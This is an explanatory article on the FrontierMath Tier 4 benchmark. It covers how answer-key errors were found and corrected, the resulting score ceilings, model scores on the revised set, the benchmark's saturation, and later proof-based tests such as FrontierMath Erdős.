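The filter that kept easy problems out of Tier 4 probably also raised its error rate. Authors kept a draft if the model's answer differed from theirs, which would almost always happen when theirs was wrong. For example, if 10 of every 100 drafts contain a fatal error and the model solves 80% of the sound ones, discarding the solved drafts leaves 18 sound problems and 10 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 10% to 36%. With a weaker model that solves only half of the sound drafts, the rate would be 18%.

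Low scores hid the errors. When a model fails 45 of 48 problems, a few failures caused by a bad answer key don't stand out. They become noticeable only when strong models solve most of the other problems and keep disagreeing with the official answers to these.

A model is more likely to object to a problem that it gets wrong, so using AI to find the errors could have led careless reviewers to remove some of the hardest problems along with the faulty ones. The review by mathematicians was a safeguard against this, and only seven problems were removed from Tier 4, which limits the harm that mistaken removals could have done.

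### The highest possible score on version 1

If all 19 faulty problems were private and no model could match the official answer to any of them, the highest possible score on version 1 would have been 29 out of 48, or 60%. The AI co-mathematician's record of 23 would then have been 79% of the maximum, and only four sound problems would still have been unsolved in May.

The assumption that all 19 problems were private is nearly right. The private set shrank from 48 problems to 41, so all seven removed problems must have been private if the number of public problems stayed at two. At most two of the 12 corrected problems can have been public. If two were, the highest possible score was 31 out of 48, or 65%.

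Some of the faulty problems may still have been answerable, since a model can guess what an ambiguous question was meant to ask or make the same mistake as the author. The base set suggests that this happened fairly often. By October 2025, AI models had between them matched the official answers to 165 of its 290 private problems, but the audit implies that at most 172 were sound. Unless a good number of the 165 were faulty, the models had solved nearly every sound problem, which is hard to believe when the best single run had scored 29%. If models also matched the official answers to faulty problems in Tier 4, the real limit was somewhat above 60%.

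GPT-5.5's score more than doubled after the corrections, from 35% on version 1 (17 of 48 problems) to 73% on version 2 (30 of 41). Removing seven problems that it had failed would have raised its score only to 41%. Epoch corrected only 12 problems, so at least one of the 13 additional correct answers must have come from luck or from different settings in the two runs. Several probably did, since GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have solved all 12.

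GPT-5.5 correctly answered 17 of the 29 problems that it could have solved, or 59%, so it should have scored about 59% on version 2 if the corrected problems were as hard as the rest. It scored 14 points higher, but with so few problems, that gap could be due to chance. The same calculation predicts 79% for the AI co-mathematician, which scored 76%.

The corrections changed the models' scores much more than their rankings, which Epoch AI found were similar on the two versions. Comparisons between models on version 1 were therefore still useful, even though the scores badly understated what the models could do.

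### Scores on the corrected problems

The main scores on version 2 are as follows, with the number of problems worked out from the percentages:

| System | Developer | Score | Solved, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 73% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 73% | 30 |
| AI co-mathematician | Google DeepMind | 76% | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83% | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 88% | 36 |
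| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 88–90% | 36 or 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 98% | 40 |

Claude Fable 5 led with 88% on the day version 2 came out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 11 of the 48 original problems in April, and the jump reflects both a better model and the corrections to the problem set. Fable 5 also scored 87% on Tiers 1-3, so the research-level tier was no harder for it than the base set that tier was meant to surpass.

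Later sources differ by one problem on Fable 5's score. 量子位 gives 90.2%, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 87.8% for both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% in its September announcement of the model. It reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which favours models with several settings. But the effect can't be large here, because Astra got only one problem wrong at its best setting and so had almost no room to benefit.

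OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't explain the result either. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, which include held-out problems that OpenAI could not see. At least 13 of the 20 held-out problems must have remained after the corrections, and Astra missed at most one of them. Its score would also have been high without the removals. If Epoch had kept the seven removed problems and Astra had failed them all, it would still have solved 83% of the original 48.

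### The last problem

Before Astra, AI systems had collectively solved all but one of the corrected problems. Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote the remaining one. AI systems had solved his two other problems using numerical shortcuts he had not intended, but this one was harder to solve that way. According to 量子位, Pantone said that Astra's solution was quite close to his own, but that by then he found it hard to be surprised.

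Pantone's comment matters because a shortcut would have earned Astra the same point but been much weaker evidence that it could do the mathematics. The comment is still one author's opinion of one solution, and it isn't evidence of how Astra solved the other problems.

Astra's single-run score was 97.6% because it got one problem wrong, but the ever-solved share reached 100% with Pantone's problem.

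量子位 reports that Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated. OpenAI used the same word in its announcement, which also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch as saying, "The story is: end of one era, start of another." Tier 4 is saturated by the strictest threshold that forecasters had used, a single-run score of 90%. It is also saturated in the more practical sense that it no longer separates the best systems. Astra solved three or four more problems than Fable 5, a lead of 7 to 10 percentage points, and the standard error of Fable 5's score alone is about 5 points. A future model can beat Astra's score by at most one problem.

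The complete set of solutions also provided a check on the corrected answer key. Because the answers are very hard to guess, an official answer is probably correct if a model reaches it independently. This evidence is weaker for any problem where the reviewers relied on an AI's answer to make the correction. In mid-November, Epoch AI's list of changes showed no corrections after June.

In October, Epoch announced Benchmark Reviews, a project that audits the quality of other people's AI benchmarks (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

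### Proofs and open problems

Every Tier 4 problem had a solution before any AI saw it, and a model could earn full marks without writing a proof. Results on other tests suggest that both conditions affected how well models did.

In October, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours to write proofs for ten research problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the anonymized results. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems on its own. ProofCouncil, a system built around Astra, solved nine but cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra. The reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses received negative average scores for their writing. Ten problems are too few for a precise comparison with Tier 4, but the results suggest that a model can be very good at finding answers and still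 write papers that a referee would send back.

Unsolved problems are harder to use in a test because there is no official answer to compare with. Epoch's first attempt was a set of 50 called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch relies on mathematicians to sort results by significance. Each solution is an object that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. This excludes most of mathematics, where a solution is a proof of a general statement, and the checking programs can also be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch removed two of the problems in July 2026 because the programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch also estimates that 10% to 40% of the set has no solution of the required form.

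FrontierMath Erdős avoids these difficulties by asking for complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, selected what became 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He chose problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human found it. A model can succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

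GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none, although all four had scored between 73% and 90% on Tier 4. A larger budget would have helped only a little. Epoch at first charged Astra at about half its real price, so the failed attempts cost well over $500. With that extra spending, Astra found one more solution, which cost $405 and did not count.

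The gap between 98% and 3% is partly due to the format. A published proof can cite a deep theorem in one line, but if Lean's library doesn't contain that theorem, the model has to prove it from scratch. Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model settled another well-known Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model might therefore find the right argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes writing the proof in Lean.

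Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. These brought the total solved to five problems at a cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved one of its two official problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so those successes were not luck. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the problems it never solved. Repetition seems to have helped with a few problems near the limit of its ability but not with most of the rest.

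The $405 solution gives an idea of the level. It settled a question that Erdős dated to 1931, when he was 18, and called "perhaps my first serious problem". Take n whole numbers between 1 and N such that no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. How small can N be? Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any positive number ε, however small, there are such sets with

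N ≤ ε × 2ⁿ.

The best previous construction had reached 0.22002 × 2ⁿ. Astra's proof uses a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero, but it doesn't show how large n has to be for a given ε. Bloom thinks a little more work could probably show this.

By 29 October, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them by proofs among the more than 700 that OpenAI released that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help, so it is not a score. But all 68 problems had been open in August, so a quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty was solved in under three months.
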